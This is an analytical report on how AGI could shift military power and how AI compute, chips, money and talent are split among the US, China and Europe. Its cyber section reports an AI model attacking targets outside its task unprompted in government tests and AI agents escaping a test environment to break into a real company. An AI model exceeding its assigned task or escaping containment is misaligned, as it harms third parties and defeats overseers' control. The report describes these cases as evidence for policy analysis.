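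The factor of 9 comes from Germany's Me 262 jet, which was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. The RAND team thinks this is probably the largest quality advantage anyone could achieve against a sophisticated opponent. Having three times as many aircraft would cancel it out. The team estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft, so the price of 300 J-20s would buy about 1,400 robotic aircraft, well above the 900 needed to match them.

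The square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at every enemy. If they fought one against one, strength would be q × N, and it would take 2,700 drones to match 300 jets. Real battles fall between the two, so the case for cheap drones is plausible but weaker than in the first calculation.

AGI would mainly remove the need for pilots and operators. Weisiger (2025) points out in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that armies could get many of the benefits of machine speed well before AGI, so part of this shift may happen without it. He also expects armies to lose drones rapidly. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming and simple nets, and any system that gives one side a clear advantage becomes the other's main target. The rate at which an army could replace its drones would therefore limit how effectively it could use them.

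The United States could buy such drones, but its armed forces would have to accept losing many of them and resist adding costly features. The RAND team therefore thinks the advantage may go to the side that reorganises best, even if its AI is not the most advanced.

### Deception and decoys

The RAND team expects AI to be at least as likely to help armies hide as to expose them. AI could find forces by combining satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, but it could also manage deception. A "fog of war machine", as the team calls it, would direct swarms of decoys, send false radio traffic and move troops while no satellite was overhead.

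The side that is hiding has a mathematical advantage. To build one picture from several sensors, a computer must work out which readings come from the same object. If two sensors each detect 20 objects, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair their readings, and every further sensor multiplies the possibilities. Good methods avoid checking them all, but the general problem is *NP-hard*, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and more computing power cannot guarantee an answer in time.

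NP-hardness doesn't make the task hopeless, because it describes the worst cases and a commander can often manage with an approximate picture. A stronger objection is that even superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have. Cheap decoys could therefore protect a weaker army from a much better-equipped one, if the weaker army could make enough of them with convincing heat and radar signatures.

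### Planning, logistics and command

Weisiger doubts that better strategy would win wars on its own, because a sensible enemy avoids being predictable. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who chooses at random loses only a third of the rounds on average, however clever the opponent. His main historical example is Germany's victory over France in 1940, which depended on a deception that the Allies could have seen through in time to cut off the attacking army. AGI might have identified the best gamble available, but that gamble could still have failed.

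Real generals are more predictable than random players, so AGI could gain by exploiting their mistakes. But it might also make mistakes, and Weisiger expects the first military systems to have blind spots that a determined enemy could find.

AGI could do more for logistics, where much of the work is calculation that staff officers do slowly, such as working out which unit needs which spare part and which road can carry it. An army that wasted less could keep more of its existing forces in the field, though it would still need enough trucks and fuel.

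Even with AGI, command in battle would probably remain divided rather than pass to one machine. The RAND team expects armies to keep today's arrangement, in which senior commanders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. Units at the front would still know things that headquarters does not, especially when the enemy is jamming communications.

### Cyber operations

A lead in AI could turn into a military advantage fastest in cyber operations, because they need no shipyard or munitions plant. Mitre (2025) asked US senators to imagine a company able to create the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of people. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, is based on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his most extreme case, a "splendid first cyber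 strike" that leaves the victim unable to launch one in return.

Planning a major cyber operation now takes skilled people a long time. CNAS (2025) suggests that AI could remove this limit by carrying out whole operations, from finding a target to causing damage.

Cyber is also the best-measured military use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on a simulated network, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its task through their software suppliers, unprompted, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI estimated that METR's 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task in human working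 time that AI models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, was doubling every 4.2 months.

The 29.2 per cent figure is hard to interpret as a measure of military power. It combines how often the model attempted the attack with how often it was able to carry it out, so the model could succeed more often if ordered to attack. A system that attacks unassigned targets is also a danger to an armed force, since it might start a conflict the government did not want. A simulation cannot show how a real defence ministry's staff would react, or whether the ministry's network resembles the simulated one.

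In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly secure test environment and broke into a real company, the AI platform Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. However, a company connected to the internet is a much easier target than a nuclear command system.

Weisiger notes that the most critical systems are often physically disconnected from outside networks, and he sees no reliable way for AGI to overcome this. Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber capability against Ukraine, yet its cyberattacks have not disabled the country. The evidence suggests that AGI would make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging, but not that it would leave an enemy defenceless.

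Defenders can use AI too. An attacker needs only one flaw in the millions of lines of code a defender has to protect, but AI could remove many flaws before anyone installs the software. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* therefore predicts that AI will favour attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. Armed forces replace old software slowly, so the attackers' advantage could last for years. AI security tools are also a risk, because an enemy who took control of one might gain access to the whole network.

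### Nuclear forces

The United States, Russia and China deter attacks on their territory because each could still retaliate after a nuclear strike. AGI could end this only by helping one side destroy the other's weapons before launch, or shoot down nearly all of them afterwards. James Fearon, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks it could do neither reliably. Defenders can add decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect their systems and find other ways to deliver a warhead. The attacker also cannot test the complete plan.

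If a state has ten missile submarines at sea, and AGI gives its enemy a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each, the chance of sinking all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. Even at 99 per cent per submarine, there is about a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives and destroys the attacker's cities, a risk few leaders would accept.

The calculation's main weakness is that it treats each submarine as a separate problem. A new sensor that could detect submarines throughout the oceans could expose all ten at once. The attacker could practise tracking them in peacetime, though it could never rehearse destroying them all within minutes. The possibility deserves attention, but it would require breakthroughs in both sensing and AI, and a large network of new sensors.

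AGI could also make nuclear forces safer from attack by providing earlier warning and helping to hide the weapons. According to Negele and colleagues, analysts disagree about whether AI would make nuclear deterrence more stable overall. One worry is that faster systems would leave leaders less time to decide whether a warning was real.

Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival much better than its other interests. A nuclear-armed state could still lose a war over a distant island or a non-nuclear partner, and a conventional advantage from AGI would matter most in such wars.

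### Whether the advantage could be decisive

The best-known argument that AGI could bring a decisive military advantage, made by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner among others, relies on the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a technologically superior coalition destroyed it quickly and with few losses. On this argument, if AGI compressed decades of research into a few years, a lead of a year or two could create an equally large technological gap.

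Critics reply that Iraq also had poor training, weak command, low morale and no allies, so its defeat overstates what technology alone could do against China or Russia. The coalition also had about five months to move its forces into place, and it fought with equipment that factories had been producing for years. The gap that mattered was between the weapons the two sides had in the field. A lead in research would decide a war only if it lasted long enough for the leading side to produce the weapons it made possible.

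Weapons that suddenly prove decisive have also been rare. Negele and colleagues list a few candidates, including the tank, stealth technology and the machine that helped break Germany's Enigma code. Even these did not bring quick victory. Britain first used tanks in 1916, and the First World War went on for another two years. History is a weaker guide if AGI can invent many weapons at once, but each would still have to be produced, and they would compete for the same factories and engineers.

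Winning battles may not be enough to impose a new government either. The United States defeated the armies of Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger thinks AGI could make occupation even harder, because people might dismiss any message that suited the occupier as machine-made propaganda.

These objections are much weaker when the opponent is a small state without nuclear weapons. A great power with AGI could probably defeat such a state's armed forces more cheaply than it could today, and might get what it wants just by threatening to attack. AGI by 2036 is more likely to change the cost of a war between great powers than to guarantee victory for one side.

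### How fear of a shift could start a war

A government bases its decisions on what it expects AGI to do, and it may be wrong. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, warns that a state might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible.

The logic of preventive war is simple. A state has reason to attack now if

p − c > r

Here p is a government's chance of winning a war today, r is its chance after the rival gets AGI, and c is the cost of war as a share of what is at stake. As an invented example, suppose the government thinks its chance will fall from 50 to 20 per cent and puts the cost at 20 per cent. Attacking now is worth 30 per cent of the stakes (50 minus 20), more than the 20 per cent it expects from waiting. If it thought its chance would fall only to 40 per cent, it would wait. Exaggerated claims about AGI lower its estimate of r and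 so make war look more attractive.

Nuclear weapons have the opposite effect because they make c enormous. Negele and colleagues also note that preventive wars have been rare, and that states can respond to a rival's progress with milder measures, such as export controls or a larger AI programme of their own. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what would make a preventive attack more likely.

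Experts disagree about whether faster development makes war more or less likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which governments cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI, so a fast and transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is dangerous because it encourages companies and states to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, which seems hard to maintain in a race that each side believes will decide its future.

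#### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of sabotage to deter states from seeking sole control of superintelligence. If one state tried, its rivals would disable the project, first by covert cyberattack and if necessary by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers already deter each other in this way.

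Michael Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Rehman and Mueller, argued in an essay that the threat to attack a rival's AI sites is not credible. Mazarr summarises their reasons in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to strike, because progress has no obvious threshold and intelligence about it is unreliable. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to block the attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that a rival's progress is hard to monitor.

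Mazarr's most fundamental objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided war because neither could gain by striking first. MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence, which would reward them for acting on suspicion.

These objections are strong against bombing but weaker against covert sabotage. A cyberattack that quietly spoiled a training run could delay a rival without destroying hundreds of buildings. But secrecy weakens deterrence, because a company that cannot tell an attack from a technical failure will not be deterred by the attack. MAIM therefore describes how states might well slow each other down, but it is much less convincing as a way to keep the peace.

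Mazarr would prefer both governments to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to disperse and protect those programmes so that they are hard to destroy. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one side could take control. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, whichever country is ahead.

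Preventive action is still under discussion in Washington. CNAS recommends a simulated crisis in which American officials would work out when and how to block a Chinese AGI project. It also advises preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first.

### The US-China dialogue

The two governments have begun to discuss these dangers. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping talked about AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" at their White House summit in September. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

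The United States and China also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. It could matter a great deal if AI agents attacked a foreign network without orders, since the victim might otherwise blame a government. But as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes, the announcement gave no starting date and did not define which incidents the channel would cover or what information the two countries would share.

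The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested discussing AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, topics on which US and Chinese interests largely coincide. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Beijing welcomed the talks but wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance.

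Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that by 11 November Bessent was describing the dialogue as established. He still expected its main work, such as sharing methods for testing models before release, to come later.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

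However, "involved" could mean very little, since it would cover an officer who approves 500 targets in ten minutes on a machine's advice. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, and the leaders met only days after Washington tightened its chip controls.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues' collection, explain why stronger limits would be hard to agree on. Military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors checking one would see the secrets of the other. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military systems recognisable, such as distinct hardware. The dialogue has so far produced a promise about human involvement and a plan for a warning channel. Both could reduce the risk of accidental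 war, but neither would stop a government from going to war if it believed it was about to lose its ability to defend itself.

### Europe's exposure

Russia is a nearer threat to Europe. Its invasion of Ukraine has already strained European defence industries, and it receives material support from China. Russia could benefit from AGI without building it, by buying AI-equipped drones from China or adapting models that anyone can download. Unlike most EU armies, it also has years of experience in replacing lost drones and finding ways around Ukraine's defences.

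Some of AGI's likely military effects would still favour Europe, which mainly needs to hold its own territory. Weisiger expects well-supplied defensive positions to become even harder to attack as AI improves, and decoys would help a defender on familiar ground. But these advantages depend on large supplies of equipment, so European armies that own small numbers of expensive weapons would gain little unless they also bought drones, decoys and air defences in very large quantities.

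The United States supplies much of what Europeans would need in a war with Russia, including satellite intelligence, long-range transport and much of their missile defence. American AGI would strengthen Europe's defence if the United States remained committed to it. If the United States withdrew, Europe would lose this support and perhaps the AI that planned and coordinated it, just as that AI was becoming more useful to armed forces. AGI could therefore make an American withdrawal more harmful than it would be today, even if Russia gained nothing from AI.

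French and British nuclear weapons would then matter more. Both countries keep at least one missile submarine at sea at all times, and France also has nuclear-armed aircraft. These forces are strong deterrents today because Russia cannot reliably find a submarine in the Atlantic. But small fleets depend more on each submarine staying hidden. With the 90 per cent chance of detection used earlier, a fleet of ten submarines at sea would have a 65 per cent chance that at least one survived. A single British submarine would have a 10 per cent chance, and one British and one French submarine together would have a 19 per cent chance.

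Nothing suggests that Russia is close to such a capability, and Britain and France could respond by sending more submarines to sea in a crisis. Britain's reliance on the United States for its missiles is a further weakness. Allies such as Estonia or Poland would also have to believe that Paris or London would risk its own destruction for them. AGI would not settle doubts about this, and a Russian advantage in conventional forces would make them more pressing.

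## How the inputs to AI are divided among the powers

American companies own most of the world's AI compute and build most of the best models. China has plenty of electricity, factories and engineers but too few advanced chips. The European Union trains good researchers but lacks most other inputs, so it depends on foreign suppliers for the best AI. If AGI arrived under these conditions, American companies would probably own most of it. China might build its own but could run far fewer copies.

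### What each input does

Training a model takes months of compute, and running a popular one takes compute for as long as people use it. A country with few data centres can rent compute abroad if the owner and the owner's government allow it.

Chips are the hardest input to replace. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips in the United States, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and South Korean companies supply much of the fast memory used with them. Other countries can import the finished chips unless an exporting government blocks the sale.

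Electricity is difficult to import in large amounts, but developers can build data centres where it is cheap. This is one reason they are building in the Gulf.

Money and researchers cross borders easily and tend to go where they are already plentiful, so an early lead in either tends to grow. Start-ups move to be near large investors, and researchers move to employers with more compute.

A finished model is the easiest thing to buy. Customers can pay to use it online or, if it is open-weight, download it and run it themselves. A country can therefore use excellent AI without owning any of the inputs.

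The table compares the three largest powers. The 2025 compute shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025). The newer compute shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and, for Europe, from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. The investment gap between the United States and China comes from King's College London, and the power capacity figures come from *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025). The chip estimates are Epoch AI's, and the remaining figures come from Negele and colleagues. An *H100-equivalent* is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

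| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute, newest estimates | 72% | about 10% | about 5% (Europe) |
| AI supercomputing, March 2025 | about 75% | 14–15% | nearly 5% |
| Leading model's score on MMLU-Pro, 2025 | 88 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 85.1 (DeepSeek V3.1) | 75.3 (Magistral Medium) |
| Notable models released in 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 (Europe) |
| Private investment in AI | about 12 times China's | about a twelfth of America's | about 6% of world start-up funding (first half of 2024) |
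| Where top researchers worked, 2022 | more than half | 12% | 8% (continental Europe) |
| Industrial electricity price, 2023 | 1 | – | 2.6 times America's |
| Power capacity added per year since 2010 | about 1 GW | about 50 GW | – |
| AI chips from the leading designer, 2026 | Nvidia: 23m H100-equivalents | Huawei: 0.88m | no comparable company |

The rows on models, start-up funding, researchers and electricity prices use data from 2022 to 2025, so those gaps may have changed. The rows on compute and chips are the most recent and show the largest American lead.

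### Where the compute is and who owns it

Pilz and colleagues searched for large AI machines and added up their computing power by country. They found only 10 to 20 per cent of all such machines. Their list includes about half of Meta's computing power but none of Apple's, and it probably overrepresents government machines, because governments publish more about what they own. They still consider the country shares reliable, because they checked them against other data.

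Epoch AI got similar results by using customs records and estimates of domestic production, rather than looking for data centres, to work out where AI chips had ended up since 2022. Because two such different methods agree, it is very likely that the United States hosts most of the world's AI compute.

China's share is less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available Chinese data as a lower bound because outsiders know little about China's computing infrastructure. The estimate also depends on the unit. Europe 2031 puts China's share at 11.5 per cent measured by the power its chips use, but only about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents. China's chips evidently need more than twice as much electricity as the world average for the same amount of computing.

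Neither of those figures includes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute. Including them would raise China's share from 5 to about 7.5 per cent. Trade records support the suspicion of large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8bn of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6bn of server exports to China.

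All these shares except the 5 and 11.5 per cent describe where the compute is, which determines whose police and courts can reach it. Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The American share is higher still, because that figure leaves out companies such as SpaceX and CoreWeave. American companies also own data centres abroad, so Europe's 5 per cent probably includes many machines that no European company controls.

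Companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Chinese companies can also rent compute outside China, which gives them access to more than they own.

Governments own little of this compute. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputing rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025. The largest known publicly owned supercomputer, El Capitan at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had 22 per cent of the computing power of Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's xAI. If the American government wanted direct control of AGI, it would probably have to rent, requisition or regulate private data centres.

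### The United States

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which acquired xAI. According to Poleg, the United States and China together account for nearly all the compute used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database.

The leading companies can spend more than most governments. According to Epoch AI, AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. The United States spends roughly that much on its armed forces. But some of the deals are circular. Nvidia's $100 billion investment in OpenAI, for example, was meant to help OpenAI buy more Nvidia chips. Chip makers, cloud companies and developers could all run short of money at once if investors lost confidence in AI.

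For now, a lack of chips and power limits the United States more than a lack of money. CNAS (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on building AI data centres, because new chip factories take years to complete. Europe 2031 estimates that world AI compute, measured by its power use, used to grow 3.4-fold a year and now grows about 2.2-fold. It expects annual growth to fall to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because chip makers won't have enough of the machines that print the finest circuits.

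Nvidia's sales show how severe the shortage is. In November 2026 the investment bank Jefferies predicted that new American export rules could cost Nvidia $44bn to $62bn in data-centre revenue next year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia expected no effect on its total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for the chips. While this shortage lasts, every advanced chip that goes to one country leaves fewer for the others.

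Electricity supply could become an equally serious limit. Europe 2031 puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. If that capacity grew 2.2-fold in a year, it would increase by 36 gigawatts, and the United States would have to add about 25 of them to keep a 70 per cent share. Yet total US generating capacity has grown by only about 1 gigawatt a year since 2010.

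US demand for electricity barely rose for much of the period, so that slow growth doesn't show how fast the country could build. But new power lines there are slow to build. Kalra and colleagues describe a 732-mile line from Wyoming to the Southwest that took more than 15 years to go from proposal to construction. China built a 1,287-mile line with more than twice the capacity in under three years.

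### China

#### What the export controls do

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. It also restricts China's access to the machines needed to make such chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines. China therefore cannot easily replace the chips it is not allowed to buy.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that China's share of AI supercomputing fell from about 40 per cent at the start of 2022 to about 15 per cent in March 2025. The export controls would cause such a fall if they worked, but Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the 40 per cent was real or a result of patchy data, so the fall is weak evidence on its own. China's difficulty in making its own chips is stronger evidence that the controls work.

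American policy on the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, has changed repeatedly, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes. In December 2025 Donald Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case, instead of refusing them by default. The chips had to pass through the United States, where they faced independent tests and a 25 per cent tariff. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sent to American customers.

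Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then held back most of the chips. About 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong in November, while several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes Beijing's restrictions to its wish to depend less on American technology.

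On 16 November the Trump administration tightened the rules again, moving to limit chip sales to data centres in other countries that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and similar chips to China, after selling $2.4bn worth there in its latest quarter. It gave no reason. China has promised unspecified countermeasures.

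Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the export controls should stay because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. The disagreement depends on whether Huawei could make many more chips if its customers had no alternative. At present it probably could not, because it is short of parts rather than customers. Extra sales would still give it more money to invest, so Huang's argument is stronger over a decade than over two years.

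#### Huawei's shortage of parts

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia, and that each will have about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. The total computing power of Huawei's chips would be less than 4 per cent of that of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the upper end of the estimate.

The main shortage is of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Huawei's best chip of 2025 used processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled these parts or obtained them through smugglers, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

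To cope with the shortage, Huawei has designed one of its new chips, the 950PR, to use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in large quantities. The slower memory limits the chip mainly to the stage at which a model reads a user's request, which needs less memory speed than writing the answer. The 950PR should account for half of Huawei's 2026 production.

Huawei's best current chip does about half as much computing as the H100, but is closer to Nvidia's chips in value for money. Epoch AI assumes that the Huawei chip will cost $20,000, compared with about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much computing per dollar, while the two offer the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei also links up to 384 chips into one system, while Nvidia's equivalent links 72, which partly makes up for the weakness of each Huawei chip. But Huawei's software is less mature,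 so its chips probably perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest.

The outlook for Chinese AI chips depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until about 2028 and on the quality of the processors after that. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China produced that year, it would reach only about 11 per cent. Chinese factories cannot yet pack transistors as densely as TSMC, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced chip-printing machines before 2030. Huawei plans to stack processors instead, but its first stacked AI chip is not due until 2030.

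These forecasts may be too pessimistic, because they extrapolate from today's methods, which China is spending heavily to replace. Demand is strong, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expects AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5bn in 2025 to $12bn in 2026. But Huawei would have to beat the forecast by a very large margin to change the balance of compute before 2030.

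#### Electricity, factories and open models

Electricity is unlikely to hold China back. Colossus used about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts each. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.3 gigawatts, or 3 gigawatts after allowing for their lower efficiency. China adds that much generating capacity in less than a month.

Kalra and colleagues caution that China's power supply has been less reliable than America's, and that its grid cannot always carry the renewable electricity the country generates. The government can override such problems by ordering state companies to build unprofitable power lines, and under a policy called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" it places new data centres near large power supplies. But more electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

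China's strength in manufacturing matters more for what happens after AGI, because factories would still be needed to make physical products. China already installs about half of the world's new industrial robots, so it may be better placed than the United States to turn AI designs into goods and weapons. An American lead in AGI might therefore produce a smaller lead in output than one would expect from the countries' shares of compute.

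Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, publish open-weight models. This suits a country short of chips, because foreign users run the models on their own hardware, but it brings in less money than selling access. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They therefore have much less to spend on the next generation of models, unless the state or a parent company makes up the difference.

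#### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

Some evidence suggests that the Chinese government is willing to spend on AGI. Since 2017 China has had a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to King's College London, its new National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, worth about $138bn, invests in AI, semiconductors and quantum computing, and provincial governments run many more funds. Together these funds could make up for part of the gap in private investment. However, the national fund covers several technologies, so its size does not show how much the government is willing to spend on AGI.

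Beijing has kept out the 600,000 H200 chips in Hong Kong, which suggests that it is in less of a hurry. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so these chips represent about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026 and would increase the compute that China had at the end of 2025 by about 30 per cent. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought that arriving first would be decisive, would probably have let them in.

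Alternatively, Beijing may fear that Washington could tamper with the chips or cut off supplies later, or it may be using the chips as leverage in trade talks. All of these explanations imply that Beijing currently values independence or bargaining power more than the fastest possible progress in AI, which fits with Chinese officials' emphasis on economic benefit.

The government therefore seems to be pursuing wide use of AI and a self-sufficient chip industry, while leaving companies free to attempt AGI. This policy could change quickly if Beijing became convinced AGI was close. It could release the chips in Hong Kong within days and order companies to pool their compute, but it could not quickly build the factories it lacks.

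### The European Union

Europe's best-known model developer is Mistral, a French company. The clearest comparison in the table uses MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in subjects from physics to law. Mistral's Magistral Medium got 24.7 per cent of the questions wrong, about twice the 12 per cent for Claude 4.1 Opus, the leading American model. DeepSeek V3.1 got 14.9 per cent wrong. Magistral Medium cost $2 to $5 per million *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model processes, while DeepSeek cost $0.50 to $2.

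Developers have since replaced all three models, and one test cannot measure everything a model does. But a more recent assessment also puts Mistral behind the leaders. California's AI law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that Mistral had not trained a model above that threshold by the end of July 2026, so by that standard the EU has no frontier developer.

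#### Money and people

Investors put more than $35bn into AI start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2024. EU start-ups received about 6 per cent of this, or about $2bn, although the EU produces 18 per cent of world output. One reason is that the EU has less money in pension funds, which can wait years for a return. EU pension assets were worth about 32 per cent of GDP in 2022, compared with 142 per cent in the United States. Nearly a third of Europe's *unicorns*, private companies worth over $1bn, moved abroad between 2008 and 2021, mostly to the United States.

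Many of Europe's leading researchers leave as well. In 2022 more than half of the world's top AI researchers worked for American organisations and only 8 per cent worked in continental Europe. Negele and colleagues say both that China has about 47 per cent of top researchers and that only 12 per cent work at Chinese institutions. The first figure is probably the share who come from China. If so, many of the people building American AI are Chinese, and American visa policy could affect the balance of talent as much as spending on universities does.

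#### Power and permits

European industry paid 2.6 times as much for electricity as American industry in 2023. A rough calculation suggests that this is a disadvantage for AI in Europe, but not a prohibitive one. The hardware in Colossus cost about $7bn, or $1.75bn a year over four years. Running it at full power would cost about $210m a year at an assumed American price of $80 per megawatt-hour, and about $540m at 2.6 times that price. The higher price would raise the combined yearly cost of hardware and power by about 17 per cent.

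Delay is more damaging, because new data centres in the EU wait about 48 months on average for approval. The computing power of the leading AI machines has grown 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate they would become about 39 times as powerful in four years. A European company could install newer chips once it had permission, but it would have missed several generations of models while it waited. Europe's separate national grids also make it harder to find enough electricity for a very large site.

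Data protection law also restricts how European companies can train AI on data they collected for another purpose. Meta paused training on its European users' data in June 2024 after a privacy group complained and the Irish regulator intervened. But developers increasingly train on AI-generated data, so privacy law probably holds Europe back less than its shortage of compute does.

More construction may not raise Europe's share of the world's AI capacity, since other regions are building too. Europe 2031 forecasts that announced projects will increase European capacity from about 2 to 21 gigawatts between the end of 2026 and 2031, but leave its share only slightly above 5 per cent.

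### Other countries

The *United Kingdom* is home to Google DeepMind, but the laboratory is American-owned. British institutions employed 8 per cent of top researchers in 2022, the same share as all of continental Europe. The government's AI Security Institute has £100m in funding, more than twice the EU AI Office's €46m, according to Negele and colleagues. Although Britain does not own a frontier model, it can therefore evaluate them better than most countries can.

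The *Gulf states* are rich in energy and state money. Under its agreement with Washington, the United Arab Emirates could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, about a twelfth of Nvidia's expected production in 2026. In return, it must match its new data centres with investment in the United States and follow American security standards. The Emirati company G42 is building a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. According to Epoch AI, G42 will run it with American companies. The campus will therefore raise the Emirates' share of compute far more than its independent control of AI.

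State money also doesn't guarantee results. Kalra and colleagues cite Neom, a planned city in the Saudi desert that the government kept funding even as it scaled back the plans and costs rose towards $1 trillion. The war in the Middle East is another risk. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

*India* supplies many of the engineers other countries rely on. About 28 per cent of Ireland's AI workforce and 13 per cent of Germany's earned their first degree there. Companies have announced about 5 gigawatts of large data centres in India, which could help it keep more of its engineers.

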